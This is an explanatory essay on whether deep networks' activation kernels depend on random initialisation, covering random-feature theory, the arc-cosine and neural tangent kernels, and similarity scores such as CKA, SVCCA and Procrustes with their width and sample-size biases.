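# Do kernels that do not depend on initialisation explain what deep networks learn?

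## What are the two questions, and what is a kernel?

A deep neural network is a function made of simple steps, called layers, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them gradually until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Because the start is random, two runs on the same data end with different weights, but usually with about the same accuracy. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The four networks classified 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly.

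The four networks have near-equal scores, but they may still work differently inside. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) ask two questions. The first is what functions trained deep networks compute, or more exactly, what their approximation class is (the set of functions that a kind of network can approximate at a stated rate as its size grows). The second is whether the learned weights and representations (the network's internal responses to its inputs) depend on the random initialisation. They approach both questions through kernels. A kernel here is a function of two inputs that measures how similar the network's internal responses to them are.

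The question about the random start matters in practice because people who study the insides of networks often study just one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify carrying a finding from one trained model to another. He starts with the easiest case, the same model retrained from another seed, meaning another random draw of starting weights. Trott used Pythia, a family of English language models with nine released seeds at each of four sizes, and looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. An attention head sets how much the processing of each token (a word or word fragment) draws on the others. Across seeds, such heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, but their position in the network varied a good deal more. A finding about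 when these heads form would therefore have held after retraining, while a finding about which particular head does this might well not have. Because of the same concern, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads help with ambiguous words, went beyond the two Pythia models it mainly used and repeated the procedure on nine seeds of the smaller one, at all 154 saved points in training.

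### From neurons to kernels

A layer takes a list of numbers z and returns another list. Each neuron in the layer produces one entry of the new list and has its own list of weights w. The neuron multiplies z and w entry by entry, adds the products to get the inner product ⟨w, z⟩, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get its activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, d.

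Write φ(x) for the list of activations in some layer when the whole network receives input x. The activation kernel of that layer is

k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ / d,

where dividing by the width keeps the number at a steady size as the layer grows. For N inputs, this gives an N-by-N table.

Two networks can have the same kernel even when none of their neurons match. For example, network A has two neurons, with activations (3, 4) on one input and (5, 0) on another, and network B has activations (5, 0) and (3, 4) on the same two inputs. Across the two inputs, A's neurons have activations (3, 5) and (4, 0), while B's have (5, 3) and (0, 4), so no neuron in A behaves like any neuron in B. The kernels are still identical because, leaving out the division by d, each input's activation vector has inner product 25 with itself and 15 with the other input's vector in both networks.

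A reflection of the plane carries A onto B. In general, two sets of activations have the same kernel exactly when a rotation carries one onto the other, where "rotation" includes reflections, as it does for Guth and colleagues. One direction of this claim follows easily because rotations preserve lengths and angles, and therefore inner products. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) gives this invariance as the geometric reason for comparing neural representations through their kernels.

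For the other half, suppose the vectors r₁, …, r_N and s₁, …, s_N have the same table of inner products. We map each weighted sum of the r's to the sum of the s's with the same weights c₁, …, c_N. The squared length of the original sum is the total of cᵢcⱼ⟨rᵢ, rⱼ⟩ over all pairs, and the squared length of its image is the same total with s in place of r. These are equal because the tables match, so the map preserves length. A sum that equals zero therefore maps to zero, so two ways of writing the same vector have the same image. A linear map that preserves every length is a rotation on the space that the r's span, and we can extend it freely to the remaining directions. If one layer is narrower than the other, we can first append zeros to its activations, as *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) does.

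### The readout, and the functions a kernel allows

Most networks end in a readout, a weighted sum of the last activations: f(x) = ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩, where φ(x) lists those activations, or features, and θ lists the readout weights. The functions we can get by varying θ while keeping φ fixed form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The norm of f in this space is the length of the shortest θ that produces f.

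The size attached to each function matters because it can affect which function is learned. Suppose the input is a single number x and the features are (1, x). The kernel is 1 + xx′, and the readouts produce every straight line a + bx, with norm √(a² + b²). If we double the second feature, the features are (1, 2x) and the kernel is 1 + 4xx′. The readouts still produce every straight line, but a slope of b needs a weight of only b/2. Steep lines therefore have smaller norms than before, and a learning method that favours small readout weights will fit a different line to the same noisy points.

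Rotating the features and the readout together changes neither f nor the length of θ. The kernel therefore determines which functions a readout can produce and at what norm, regardless of which features produce the kernel. *Learning functions, operators and dynamical systems with kernels* (2025) presents the general theory, in which every feature map defines an RKHS and many feature maps can define the same one.

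*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reviews a dispute over how loosely to define "the same representation", to which the straight lines are also relevant. One camp would treat two representations as equal whenever an invertible linear map connects them, since the next layer could undo the map. By that standard (1, x) and (1, 2x) are the same. The other camp replies that such stretching affects training, and that the looser standard stops distinguishing between full-rank representations when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, because they all count as equal. Kernel-based scores, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), take the stricter view. That seems the right choice for questions about what a network learns from limited data, since the norm helps determine the answer.

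### Five things that might depend on the seed

"Does it depend on the seed?" can mean at least five things. One is whether the weights differ between seeds. They almost always do, partly because, as Li and colleagues point out, shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their outgoing connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes.

Shuffling is easy to correct for, so one can check whether each neuron in one network has a counterpart in another. Li and colleagues paired first-layer neurons by how strongly their activations correlated across the validation images. The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst around 0.3, so some neurons recur from seed to seed, while others seem to have no single counterpart.

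A neuron with no single partner in another network may still correspond to a group of neurons there. Each neuron's activations on N inputs form a vector of N numbers, and a group of neurons spans a subspace, which is the set of all weighted sums of their vectors. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to span a subspace of human faces where another uses five. One of the six would then be paired with a nearly unrelated neuron, although the two groups carry the same information. They report that the networks shared such subspaces but spanned them with different neurons. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) bases its whole comparison on subspaces because the next layer takes weighted sums of the activations.

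Comparing kernels is a stricter test than comparing the spans of whole layers. Equal kernels imply equal spans, but (1, x) and (1, 2x) have the same span and different kernels. Equal kernels do not imply that single neurons match, as in the example of networks A and B.

Two networks with equal kernels can still have different output functions if their readouts differ. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks' outputs disagree, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole disagreement. The reverse does not hold, since two networks can agree on every answer while their kernels differ. Accuracy is a weaker test than any comparison of outputs, because four networks that each get about 58.7% of images right need not get the same images right.

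### A kernel that settles down without training

Of the five, the kernel is the one whose independence from the seed can be shown with a short calculation. The calculation uses random features, which are the activations of a layer whose neurons' weights are drawn independently from one distribution. The idea comes from Rahimi and Recht's 2007 paper, *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, which aimed to speed up kernel methods. These methods become very slow on large datasets when they work with the full table of inner products, so the paper replaced the exact kernel with the inner product of a modest number of random features. On a census dataset of 32,000 people, a simple linear fit to 500 random sinusoids gave 14.9% error in 9 seconds, against 15.1% in 7 minutes for an exact kernel machine. This works because the inner product of random features is a sample average, which converges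 to the exact kernel as the number of features grows.

An untrained layer of ReLU neurons receives two inputs of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart. Each weight in the layer is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each neuron produces one activation for each input, and the kernel is the average, over the layer, of the product of these two activations.

Only the part of w lying in the plane of the two inputs affects p, and within that plane every direction is equally likely. Both activations are positive only if w points within 90 degrees of both inputs, which leaves a wedge of 180 − 60 = 120 degrees. For two thirds of the neurons, then, p is exactly zero. Averaging over the wedge gives, for any angle θ in radians,

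k = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π).

This is the arc-cosine kernel that Cho and Saul derived in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009), except that their definition includes a factor of 2. At 60 degrees, this kernel equals (0.866 + 1.047) / 6.283, or about 0.304.

A real layer has finitely many neurons, so its kernel misses 0.304 by some amount that depends on the seed. How much? The average of p² follows from the next formula in Cho and Saul's family, (3 sin θ cos θ + (π − θ)(1 + 2 cos² θ)) / (2π), which at 60 degrees is about 0.707. The variance of p is therefore 0.707 − 0.304², or 0.614, and its standard deviation is 0.78. The average of d independent copies has a standard deviation of 0.78/√d:

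| Width | Seed-to-seed standard deviation | Range holding about two thirds of seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.078 | 0.23 to 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.0078 | 0.297 to 0.312 |

At width 100, the seed still matters a lot, with a typical error of about a quarter of the value. At width 10,000, it hardly matters, even though two layers with different seeds may not share a single weight. This follows from the law of large numbers, which also makes a poll of 10,000 people steadier than a poll of 100.

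Guth and colleagues prove a version for any distribution of weights with finite fourth moments, given inputs of finite average squared length and a nonlinear function of bounded slope. The mean squared error of the kernel is at most a constant divided by the width, and the constant does not depend on the number of input dimensions. A rotation then aligns the activations with those of an infinitely wide layer. The squared error of this alignment shrinks at least as fast as one over the width raised to some power between 0 and 1/4, a slow rate that they suspect is pessimistic. Reordering the neurons instead of rotating the activations does much worse, because each neuron would need a close match in the other network, and the number of neurons required for that rises steeply with the input dimension.

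The theorem also connects the two questions in this one-layer case, because the limiting kernel describes both what stops depending on the seed and which functions wide layers can approximate. For any function f in the kernel's RKHS, the network's output approaches f as the width grows, provided the readout rotates with the activations. The squared error is proportional to the square of f's norm.

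However, the number 0.304 does not depend on photographs, labels or language. Wide untrained networks also have similar kernels, so similarity between the kernels of two trained networks is, alone, weak evidence that they learned anything in common.

A kernel that agrees across seeds can still depend on the initialisation law, which is the distribution and scale from which each seed's weights are drawn. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) gives a formula in which the kernel is proportional to the variance of the weights, so doubling the variance raises the limit from 0.304 to 0.609 for every seed. A law that favours some input directions over others changes the kernel's shape as well as its scale.

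The law can matter far more once training starts. Guth and colleagues note that under some initialisation schemes, the weights of a very wide network barely move, and a kernel fixed at the start (the neural tangent kernel, built from the network's gradients) determines everything it learns. This is called the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the hidden features change substantially. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe the same split in the infinite-width limit, where every way of scaling the starting weights and learning rates that keeps training stable and non-trivial either freezes the features or lets them evolve.

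The polling argument assumes that neurons are independent. Before training, they are independent by construction. Training then updates every neuron using an error that they all produced together, and the weights in deeper layers adapt to whatever rotation the seed produced in the layers below. Guth and colleagues propose the rainbow model to explain how the averaging could still work despite this dependence.

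## How similar are the kernels of networks trained from different seeds?

The averaging argument guarantees similar kernels only for wide untrained layers, so researchers have trained networks from several seeds and compared them. Simon and colleagues list shared representations across models among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain. How similar the representations appear depends a good deal on the similarity score and the baseline.

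### Three scores

Suppose we feed the same n inputs to two networks and record one layer's activations from each in tables X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Before computing any of the scores below, we centre both tables by subtracting each column's average from its entries.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average correlation across pairs. Because the weights can take any values, applying an invertible linear map to the activations, such as a rotation or a stretch, leaves the score unchanged. But faint, noisy directions count as much as strong ones. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) therefore kept only the strongest directions in each layer,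 enough to account for 99% of the variance, and applied CCA to those.

Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the kernels directly:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons, but it equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the entry in XXᵀ times the matching entry in YYᵀ. These two tables are the centred activation kernels, up to a constant. If we write each kernel out as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one constant leaves it unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others does not.

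The Procrustes distance between X and Y is the distance that remains after rotating Y to match X as closely as possible. It is the minimum of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations Q, and the Q that achieves this minimum is called the alignment rotation. The squared distance equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY (the factors by which that table stretches space along its principal axes). Only rotations leave the distance unchanged, so overall scale matters unless we first rescale both tables to length 1. After rescaling, s is a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

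The scores can disagree sharply. Let u, v and w be three uncorrelated patterns of response across the inputs, each of length 1, and give each network two neurons:

| Activations in the two networks | SVCCA | CKA | Procrustes similarity s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u, v) and (u, 3v) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| (3u, v) and (3u, w) | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If two networks have the same features at different strengths, their SVCCA score is perfect but their CKA score is not. If they share a strong feature but have nothing in common in a weaker one, their CKA is almost perfect, because CKA weights each direction by its variance. Two networks with a CKA near 1 can therefore differ in weak directions, and even make different predictions. A single score also doesn't show which features two networks share, a limit that *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes when describing its own comparison of 30 seeds.

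Because CKA centres the features, even a score of exactly 1 does not guarantee that two kernels have the same RKHS norm. The features (1, x) and (1, 2x) from the straight-line example have a CKA of 1, because centring removes the constant feature and the other two differ only in scale.

### The early experiments

Raghu and colleagues first trained two networks from different random starts to reproduce four simple functions of a single number. The most active neurons in the two networks responded quite differently, but the leading pairs of SVCCA directions were almost identical apart from their sign. They then trained two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In a layer of 512 neurons, the top 25 directions that SVCCA had matched between the networks gave nearly the same accuracy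 as the whole layer. Far more individual neurons were needed to do as well, whether chosen at random or for their high activations. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that networks share subspaces more reliably than they share neurons.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, tested the similarity scores themselves on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they used a score to pick the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, and between 9.9% and 15.1% of the time with SVCCA, depending on how they averaged the correlations. Guessing among the nine candidate layers would be right about 11% of the time.

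If kernels at a given depth varied freely from seed to seed, no score based only on kernels could match layers this well. But the corresponding layer only has to score higher than the other layers, and it could do that with a CKA of 0.6 or 0.99. Choosing a score this way is also somewhat circular, because Kornblith and colleagues assume that networks trained from different initialisations should be similar, and they prefer the score that gives this result.

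SVCCA's failure also depended on the architecture. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten English-to-German translation models built as Transformers, the architecture that language models use. Using linear CKA, they identified the right sublayer out of 12 between 73.6% and 95.6% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer they read the activations. With SVCCA, the range was 75.9% to 90.8%, and one version of plain CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four places. This is possibly because they had 75,804 tokens to compare, and looser scores such as CCA break down only when inputs are scarce relative to neurons.

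They also varied the width of the convolutional networks. CKA between networks trained from different initialisations rose towards 1 as the layers got wider, and early layers levelled off at smaller widths than later ones. This is what we would expect if trained kernels concentrate as untrained ones do. However, networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network in the study, which fits less well. If narrow networks scattered at random around the wide network's kernel, the widest network should have been the closest match, since it would have little scatter. So greater width seems to shift the kernel that networks settle around, as well as reducing the scatter.

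The agreement was mostly in the strongest directions. In the layer just before the readout, which had 64 units, two networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, which may reflect the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The networks also seem to have agreed to some extent on how images within a class relate to one another, because CKA computed within single classes was similar to CKA over all the images.

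### Recent measurements

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover a wider range of networks, though often with only three or four seeds. *TextTeacher* (2026) compares three small vision transformers trained from different seeds. Their early layers were similar, but their deeper layers differed substantially. The deeper layers were more alike when training included an extra objective derived from language.

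Adding tasks had a similar effect in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026). CKA between models trained on the same tasks from different seeds rose with the number of tasks, and models trained on different tasks also became more alike. At the fifth layer, CKA between single-task models was as low as 0.48, while every pairing of different two-task models scored above 0.84. Each additional task plausibly rules out some of the kernels that would have been good enough for the other tasks. If so, variation between seeds depends on what the network has to learn as well as on its architecture and width.

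The evidence on language models is less direct. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports CKA between pairs of layers within a single model, which gives a map of how similar the layers are to one another. Maps from three seeds correlated above 0.99 after 10 billion tokens of training. The models' layers therefore relate to one another in much the same way, but two networks could have the same map without sharing a kernel at any layer. Some of these models also started with blocks carried over from earlier training on formal derivations, so their initial weights may have been more alike than three fully random initialisations.

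In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four seeds of a 3-million-parameter language model. They perturbed the weights of each of its 16 attention heads and estimated how the error on each token moved with the overall error. They drew a map for each seed, placing tokens with similar estimates across the heads close together. Tokens of the same kind, such as word endings or numbers, tended to fall in the same parts of the map for all four seeds. This comparison was made by eye, and it concerns sensitivity to the weights rather than activation kernels. In the seed they studied most closely, a single direction accounted for about 95% of the variance, which probably explains much of the resemblance in the maps' overall shape.

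### Untrained networks already agree

Since kernels can concentrate without any training, some of the similarity between trained networks might already be present at initialisation. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) measures how similar networks are before training, using a score called neighbourhood overlap. For each input, each network has a list of the ten other inputs whose activations are closest to that input's. The score is the fraction of neighbours that two networks' lists share, averaged over all inputs.

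Untrained vision networks with the same architecture and different seeds had a mean overlap of 0.83, and every architecture family scored between 0.72 and 0.89. Two unrelated networks compared on a thousand inputs would score about 0.01. Untrained networks from different vision families still overlapped by about 0.54. Language models had lower and more varied overlaps, at 0.4 to 0.8 within a family and about 0.35 between families. So we would learn very little about training from an overlap of 0.8 between two trained vision networks if we had no untrained comparison.

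The agreement between trained networks is apparently not just left over from initialisation, because the overlap between trained and untrained vision networks averaged only 0.19. Training changes most of an input's nearest neighbours, so two trained networks that agree closely must have changed in similar ways. Kornblith and colleagues had found the same pattern with CKA, which was much lower between a trained and an untrained network than between two trained ones.

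The starting kernel might still influence the trained one. Pairs of families whose kernels overlapped more before training also tended to overlap more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.69 across 21 pairs of vision families and 0.91 across 42 pairs of text families. But these pairs differ in architecture, and similar architectures could produce similar kernels both before and after training.

*The Platonic Defense* (2026) puts the untrained baseline far lower, reporting that trained models were 30 to 100 times more aligned than their randomly initialised counterparts. CKA cannot exceed 1, so a thirtyfold rise in CKA would imply an untrained score of about 0.03 or less. Part of the gap may come from architecture, since 0.83 is for copies of one design. But overlap between untrained vision families was still 0.54, so the choice of score probably matters too. An untrained baseline is therefore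 only useful if it uses the same architectures, inputs and score as the trained comparison.

Models trained on different data are another useful baseline. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) centres on this comparison, using 25 GPT-2-small language models trained from five seeds on each of five collections of text. CKA between seeds shows how reproducible a representation is, and CKA between collections shows how distinctive it is. If CKA were 0.9 both between seeds and between collections, the agreement between seeds would reveal little about what the models had learned from their text.

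### How width and sample size inflate the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* why even two layers with nothing in common have a CKA above zero. Suppose that both layers have width d and that every activation is independent noise with variance 1. Each entry of YᵀX/(n − 1) estimates the covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other. The true covariance is zero, but with n inputs the estimate is typically off by about 1/√(n − 1). CKA adds up the squares of all d² entries, so the errors cannot cancel, and the expected sum is d²/(n − 1).

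We can turn this into an approximate score. On the same scale, the denominator of CKA comes to about d + d²/n, where the d comes from the neurons' own variances and the rest from chance covariances within each layer. Two unrelated layers therefore have a CKA of roughly

(d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d).

With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.09 at width 100, 0.5 at width 1,000 and 0.89 at width 8,000.

Real activations are usually spread less evenly across directions, which reduces the bias. If the variances along a layer's principal directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the same calculation holds with d replaced by the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which *Language, Not Code Abstraction* uses to estimate how many directions carry substantial variance. If a layer of width 1,000 had a participation ratio of 20, its chance CKA on 1,000 inputs would be about 0.02 instead of 0.5. The bias therefore has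 to be measured for each pair of networks.

Width also inflates CKA when two layers are related. In an example from Gröger and colleagues, half the variance of each activation comes from a shared signal, and the true CKA is 0.25. As the width grows with the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA rises to 1. This happens because, in a very wide layer of independent neurons, the activation vectors of different inputs are nearly at right angles. Both kernels then have large entries on the diagonal and entries close to zero elsewhere, so they look alike whatever the neurons encode.

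This complicates the 2019 result on width, because Kornblith and colleagues compared all their networks on the same test images, so some of the rise towards 1 could be an artefact of estimation. Some of the rise is probably real, but separating that part from the artefact would take a corrected score or many more inputs. Guth and colleagues later tested the rainbow model partly by measuring the error that remains after alignment in scattering networks and ResNet-18.

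When researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match, deeper networks can also score higher by chance because they have more pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Studies of seeds can avoid this bias by comparing layers at the same depth.

As a remedy, Gröger and colleagues propose keeping X fixed, randomly reordering the rows of Y so that the inputs no longer correspond, and computing the score again. They repeat this at least 200 times and take the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the raw score, or zero if s is below τ. With τ at 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.6. If the reported score is the best match over many layers, they apply each shuffle to every layer and take the best match again.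 *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure for every measure it considers.

Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that as networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some are trained on images and others on text. Gröger and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model in each of 204 pairs, using 1,024 captioned images, and measured how strongly similarity rose with the language model's ability. They used fewer pairs for Procrustes.

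| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbourhood overlap (ten neighbours) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Neighbourhood overlap hardly changes because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a much weaker one, so the table alone does not rule out global convergence. Calibration mostly removed the growth in global similarity with scale, but all 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on both global and local scores.

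It is unclear how much of this applies to seeds, because the models in these pairs differ in architecture, data and type of input, whereas two networks that differ only in seed share all three. Calibration makes little difference when the raw score between seeds is very high. Even with τ at 0.5, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.96. The claim that wide networks agree more than narrow ones is the most likely to be affected, because the bias alone would produce that pattern.

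Shuffling is also no substitute for the untrained baseline, because it tests whether two layers are related at all, and untrained vision networks with an overlap of 0.83 would pass easily. Gröger and colleagues fed the same Gaussian noise to pairs of unrelated random networks and found that raw CKA rose with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. They call the rise an artefact, yet the kernels of wide random networks do converge when the inputs are the same. Both statements can be true if the shared kernel contains little beyond each input's similarity to itself, because shuffling the inputs leaves such a kernel unchanged. Photographs have much more structure than noise, so on photographs the agreement between untrained networks can be both real and unrelated to learning.

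### Which layers agree least

In vision networks, the later layers usually differ most between seeds. Kornblith and colleagues found that these layers needed more width than earlier ones to become similar, and *TextTeacher* reports that they varied most in its vision transformers. Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks with and without batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training, and found that they differed most at the last convolutional layer.

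Early layers seem to depend less on the task than later ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, developed similar early layers but not similar later ones. Perhaps the general statistics of photographs largely determine the early kernels, while later kernels also depend on the labels and on any differences passed up from the layers below. The order in which layers settle may also matter. Raghu and colleagues found that layers near the input settled first, so later layers spent much of training adapting to inputs that had already stabilised.

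The pattern may not hold outside image classification. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, CKA between models trained on different single tasks was higher in later layers than in earlier ones.

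## What do fixed infinite-width kernels answer, and where do they fail?

The averaging argument stays valid after training if the network is so wide that training barely changes its hidden layers. The initialisation kernel describes such a network when we train only the readout, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes it when we train all the weights. Neither kernel depends on the labels, so the effect of the seed is simple to work out, but both kernels leave out much of what ordinary networks learn.

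### The kernel of a random network

The arc-cosine formula gives the kernel of one random layer. For a deeper network we can repeat the calculation, because each layer's kernel depends on the layer below only through that layer's kernel. Take two inputs, x and x′. A neuron in layer ℓ + 1 forms a weighted sum of the activations below, using independent Gaussian weights, and gets a number u for x and u′ for x′. In a wide network, u and u′ follow a joint Gaussian distribution across neurons, and its variances and covariance are the kernel values of layer ℓ. The next kernel is an average over that distribution:

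Σₗ₊₁(x, x′) = E[σ(u) σ(u′)],

where σ is the nonlinear function and Σ₀(x, x′) is the inner product of the inputs.

Multiplying the ReLU by √2 keeps the average squared activation at 1 in every layer for an input of length 1. Two such inputs 60 degrees apart start with a kernel value of 0.5, which rises to 0.609 after one layer (twice the earlier 0.304), 0.684 after two and 0.738 after three. For two inputs at right angles, the value rises from 0 to 0.318, 0.494 and 0.605. The kernel value of every pair drifts towards 1, so a very deep random network hardly distinguishes between inputs. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2017), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, show that the kernel of a fully connected network, in which each neuron receives every activation from the layer below, degenerates with depth for any nonlinear activation function.

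They also work out how wide a network must be for its kernel to come within ε of its infinite-width limit. For ReLU networks, this width grows as depth²/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor. For the smooth, bounded activation functions they consider, their bound on the width grows exponentially with depth. As with a single layer, a readout from a wide enough network can approximate the functions in the limiting kernel's RKHS.

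That RKHS depends on the network's architecture. In an example from Daniely and colleagues, the input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and only functions with norm at most n^1.001 are allowed. For a one-layer fully connected network, these functions include products of two inputs but not of three or more. If a convolutional layer comes first, with a window slightly narrower than log n, they also include much more complicated functions of neighbouring inputs.

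The output of a random network is a sum of many independent terms, so in the wide limit the starting function f₀ is a draw from a Gaussian process. Its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and the initialisation kernel gives their covariances. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, credit Radford Neal with first noting this connection, in 1994.

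### Training every layer

Now suppose we train all the weights θ with very small gradient steps, to reduce the squared error ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Close to the starting weights θ₀, the output is approximately linear in the weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ⟨g(x), θ − θ₀⟩,

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start. This is a readout whose features are the entries of g(x). Its kernel, k(x, x′) = ⟨g(x), g(x′)⟩, is the NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced.

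Gradient descent moves θ at the rate −Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) g(xᵢ). Taking the inner product with g(x) tells us how the output at x changes:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Let X be the list of training inputs, K the table of kernel values between them, and r the list of errors f(X) − y. On the training inputs the equation becomes dr/dt = −Kr, so r(t) = exp(−Kt) r(0). If K is positive definite, every error shrinks to zero, fastest along the directions in which K has its largest eigenvalues. At any other input, the output changes by −k(x, X) times the total error accumulated over time, and that total is K⁻¹r(0). The trained function is therefore

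f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

The second term is kernel regression without regularisation, which gives the smallest-norm function in the NTK's RKHS that takes the values y − f₀(X) on the training inputs.

All this assumes that g(x) stays the same during training. Jacot and colleagues prove that it effectively does in the infinite-width limit. The NTK converges to a limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters, and it stays fixed throughout training. Each weight moves by a vanishing amount, but there are so many weights that together they still change the output. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that for small enough learning rates, the gap between the network and its linear approximation stays on the order of 1/√width throughout training.

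The limiting NTK has its own recursion:

kₗ₊₁ = kₗ · E[σ′(u) σ′(u′)] + Σₗ₊₁, with k₀ = Σ₀.

The last term comes from training the readout, and the product comes from training the layers below it. For our two inputs at 60 degrees and a single hidden layer, one third of the neurons are active on both inputs. The product of the scaled ReLU's slopes at the two inputs is 2 for those neurons and 0 for the rest, so its average is 2/3. The NTK for this pair is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.609 = 0.942. For an input paired with itself, it is 1 + 1 = 2.

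This behaviour, the lazy regime, results from how we scale the network and not from width alone. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, a 2018 paper, shows that almost any model trains this way if its output starts near zero and we multiply that output by a large enough constant. A tiny change in the weights then fits the labels and leaves the gradients almost unchanged. Large starting weights have the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network.

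### The same kernel but different outputs

In the lazy limit, both original questions have exact answers. Every trained function is f₀ plus a member of one RKHS, which the architecture and initialisation law determine before training. The kernel is the same for every seed.

The trained function, however, still depends on the random seed. Since the initial function f₀ averages to zero over seeds, the average trained function is k(x, X)K⁻¹y. For each seed, the trained function differs from this average by f₀(x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X), which is zero on the training inputs but generally not elsewhere.

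This remainder can be large. Suppose we train the one-hidden-layer network on a single example with label 1 and test it on an input 60 degrees away. The average prediction is the ratio of kernel values, 0.942/2, or about 0.47. Before training, the outputs on the two inputs each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.609. The remainder has variance 1 + 0.47² − 2 × 0.47 × 0.609, or about 0.65, so its standard deviation is about 0.8. Although the network is infinitely wide and every seed has the same kernel, only about two thirds of seeds would give a prediction between −0.3 and 1.3.

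Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks of width 50 and ten of width 1,000 on four points of a circle, and the spread of the trained functions was very similar at both widths. If the spread had shrunk with width as a kernel's random variation does, it would have been over four times smaller at width 1,000. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples, and the mean and variance of the outputs followed the theoretical curves throughout training.

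The trained predictor still depends on the starting function f₀ when the loss changes. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, combined with a penalty on the parameters. For wide networks, one can still sample a trained predictor by sampling f₀ and applying a fixed map to it.

We can remove this variation between seeds, so it isn't fundamental to learning. If we subtract f₀ from the network's output before training, the gradients stay the same and the starting function becomes zero, so every seed ends at k(x, X)K⁻¹y. Averaging the outputs of many networks also works, because the terms that depend on f₀ cancel.

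### Hidden features that do not change

A more serious problem is that hidden activations barely move during training in the lazy limit. The activation kernels stay the same as at random initialisation, so they match across two seeds only because neither network has learned new features. In real vision networks, by contrast, training changes most of an input's nearest neighbours.

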